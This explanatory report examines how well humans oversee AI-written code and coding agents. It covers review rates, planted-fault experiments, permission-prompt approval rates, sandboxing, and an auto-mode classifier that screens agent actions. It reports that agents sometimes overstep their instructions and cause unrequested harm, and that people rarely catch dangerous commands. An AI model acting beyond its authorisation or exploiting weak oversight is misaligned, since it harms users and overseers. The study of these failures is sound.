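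### Why a flat revert rate doesn't show that checking held up

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. At this company, reverts fell slightly as a share of pull requests, and the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%. A manager could take these figures as proof that less human review did no harm.

The merge rate can't show whether engineers are checking well, because a lenient reviewer approves bad changes as readily as good ones. The revert rate is more useful, but it counts only faults that someone notices and traces to a particular change, which they then decide to undo. Suppose 4% of merged changes contain a serious fault and engineers revert half of those, giving a revert rate of 2%. If weaker checking raises the share of faulty changes to 8%, and busier engineers revert only a quarter of them,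 the revert rate is still 2%.

Engineers can also leave a faulty change in place and fix it with a new one. He and colleagues estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times as developers used more AI, while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8 times. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or new ones.

He and colleagues conclude that code quality did not suddenly drop. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature there. The AI reviewers may also have caught faults that tired colleagues would have missed. The conclusion is fair, but the researchers accept that their measures miss many defects and the cost of maintaining the code later.

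### Volume and authorship in open-source projects

Evidence from public projects is broader but less detailed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated and human-written pull requests in the same projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Most of the AI-generated pull requests received no review, and AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place.

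*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a smaller difference in open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with a trace. The gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it comes from people who submit many changes. This fits the company's results, where an AI-written request was as likely to get a human review as any other request from the same author in the same month, so the volume of changes seems to have reduced review more than the use of AI did.

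The people who submit AI-assisted changes may also know the code less well. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), projects approved AI-assisted changes faster and with less scrutiny when the submitter had little ownership of the code than when the submitter was a core member. The reverse was true for changes written without AI.

### Whether reviewers find planted faults

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had 447 Microsoft engineers each review four pieces of code. Three of the four contained two to four seeded bugs. Each piece came with a randomly assigned note saying that its author had or had not used AI.

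The AI label had no detectable effect on the ratings or on the number of comments. Some engineers left no comments even on faulty code, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one. They report the number of comments but not the number of bugs found, so the study doesn't measure how well the engineers caught faults. The researchers also couldn't tell how many engineers noticed the label. Almost all of the engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves, so learning that a colleague had done the same gave them little idea where to look.

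Engineers rated identical code as better and more secure when it was labeled as a senior colleague's. The number of comments didn't differ by the author's rank, but if engineers also read senior colleagues' code less critically, an AI-written mistake could get through review more easily under a senior engineer's name.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment that counted the faults reviewers found. Twenty-nine developers carried out 72 reviews of code with planted problems, either unaided or starting from a review attributed to AI. They kept 89% of the issues the AI raised, yet those who started from ChatGPT's review found no more of the serious problems than those who worked unaided. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which seems to summarise the same experiment, adds that the AI's review redirected reviewers' attention and helped them find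 more minor problems, but saved no time. The experiment was small and used a now-old AI model. A newer model would probably flag more of the serious faults, but reviewers might still neglect the lines it doesn't flag.

Neither experiment randomly assigned engineers to a course or a set of guidelines, so neither shows whether training helps. A general warning about AI mistakes would probably add little. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but the checks they reported were largely the same for both. They may lack the time or a practical way to act on their distrust.

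Practice on real AI mistakes might help more, as it did for the students in Berlin who had encountered a wrong diagnosis. A company could test this by giving half its engineers such practice, then planting faults in copies of ordinary pull requests and setting its software to block anyone from merging those copies. It could compare the share of faults each half found a month later.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

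A coding agent edits files and runs commands on an engineer's computer. In its most cautious setting, it shows a permission prompt before each risky step, and the engineer approves or refuses. The engineer has to decide in seconds, often dozens of times a day, and nearly every command is harmless.

Most of the published figures are self-reported by Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code and benefits commercially if people can leave it running. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfectly careful engineer will approve 97, so neither figure proves carelessness.

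Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). An AI classifier that Anthropic had built to screen commands blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers refused only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. Using both checks would have stopped

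(937 + 6) / 1,053 ≈ 89.6%,

so the human added about half a percentage point. But the testers were not working on their own code, and an engineer whose own database was at risk might have read more carefully. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this test.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Alert fatigue could explain this decline, but not why testers failed to stop about five out of six dangerous commands near the start. Few people expect a dangerous command when almost all the others have been safe, and baggage screeners miss rare weapons for a similar reason.

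Agents' approval prompts are often uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear. For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script without showing what the script will delete. Listing the affected files in the prompt would help with that, whereas a course on reading commands would not.

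Anthropic says users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give users more to judge, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out, whereas most permission requests show a single line of code. But a user may reject a plan simply because she prefers another approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how well people detect danger.

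### What changes with experience

Engineers give agents more freedom as they get used to them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic figures showing that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users.

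Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. For example, in recorded sessions, Anthropic attributed 17% of interruptions to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive, and 7% to users wanting to do the next step themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

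Many users also bypass the prompts while continuing to use the tool, like nurses who taped barcodes to a doorframe. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had switched the permission checks off at some point or told the agent not to ask again about certain commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

### What follows when there are fewer prompts

A sandbox can reduce permission prompts by confining the agent to certain folders and websites, so that it asks only when it needs to go outside them. Both restrictions are necessary, because an agent with free access to the network could send out any password it found, and one with free access to files could tamper with the sandbox itself. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal testing.

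Like a security key for logins, a sandbox limits the damage even if nobody is paying attention. But the 84% figure counts prompts, so it doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. The sandbox also needs new settings whenever the agent needs a new tool, and Anthropic itself describes it as high-maintenance.

A second way is to reserve scrutiny for riskier actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without asking, since the engineer can inspect and undo the edits later. A classifier checks almost everything else. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the engineer.

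In an earlier evaluation, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 27%. Anthropic said that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

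Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so engineers doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. According to Anthropic, firms that adopted auto mode found that people using it shipped about 25% more pull requests. If auto mode caused the increase, some of the checking it saved moved to the review of those pull requests.

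Reducing the number of permission prompts doesn't necessarily improve people's decisions about those that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. The first group was asked to approve each action, the second had an AI model review the actions, and the third wrote standing rules to allow, forbid or ask about actions such as spending money.

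The rules cut prompts from 18.0 to 10.9 per person. But the group with rules blocked a smaller share of the unauthorised actions than the group asked to approve each action, by 20 percentage points (confidence interval 8 to 32). People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the unauthorised actions when asked. People had approved 133 of the 148 unauthorised actions that went through.

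Even so, these figures imply that people asked to approve each action blocked about 60% of the unauthorised ones, far more than the 14% in Anthropic's test. Yan's sessions were short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and unauthorised actions were common, at seven in 18. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these factors mattered most.

### Redesigning the review queue

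Teams can apply similar ideas to pull requests. Each of the five options below has a plausible benefit and a likely weakness.

| Option | Possible benefit | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller changes | Less to read at once | More requests to approve |
| Automated tests before human review | Reviewers don't spend time on faults a test can catch | Tests miss rules that nobody wrote down |
| AI reviewer that flags lines | Finds faults people overlook | Draws attention away from unflagged lines |
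| Required approver | Someone has to respond | Secures an approval, not a reading |
| Limit on open requests | Keeps volume within what reviewers can read | Slows output |

Smaller changes are an obvious remedy at a company where the typical pull request has nearly doubled in length, but an engineer who has to approve ten pull requests instead of one 600-line change may click through the last few. If managers count merged pull requests as output, splitting the change also makes the team look ten times as productive for the same work.

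Tests and AI reviewers catch different faults. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a small set of experiments with planted bugs. Claude found all five textbook errors, such as a mishandled leap year, but when a bug was visible only to someone who knew the rules of the business, AI reviewers found it anywhere from never to every time. For example, a shop's software might discount orders of exactly £50 when the discount is meant only for orders over £50. The code would look sensible, but an automated test based on the written rule would catch the error every time. If the AI writes both the code and the test, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, so a person who knows the rule should check the test.

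AI reviewers can add to human review without replacing it. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) found that ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. It also raised many issues they had not, about 40% of which were meaningful. The other 60% would take up reviewers' time and could lead them to ignore the tool. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that developers at one company marked 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments as resolved, which suggests they were useful but doesn't show how many serious faults the tool caught.

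The timing of the AI's review may also matter. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish firm WirelessCar generally preferred to see it at the start instead of asking for it, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. But the meal-planning experiment showed that preference is a poor guide to how well a design works.

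Only 68% of pull requests at the company that doubled its output had a human approver, so requiring one for every change would have meant about 1.5 times as many reviews. Reviewers there were already approving most requests without comment, and they would probably have done the same with the extra ones. A required approver is more useful on a team with few enough changes for the approver to read.

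A limit on open pull requests controls the volume directly. If a team opens 100 pull requests a week and can read 80 carefully, the backlog grows by 20 a week unless reviewers start skimming. An engineer who reaches the limit has to help clear the queue before she opens another. This would conflict with a target for merged pull requests, so a company would have to decide which it wanted more.

He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much is reviewed and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without a human. A team could then reserve careful reading for code that handles payments or logins, and leave a reworded help page to the tests and the AI reviewer.
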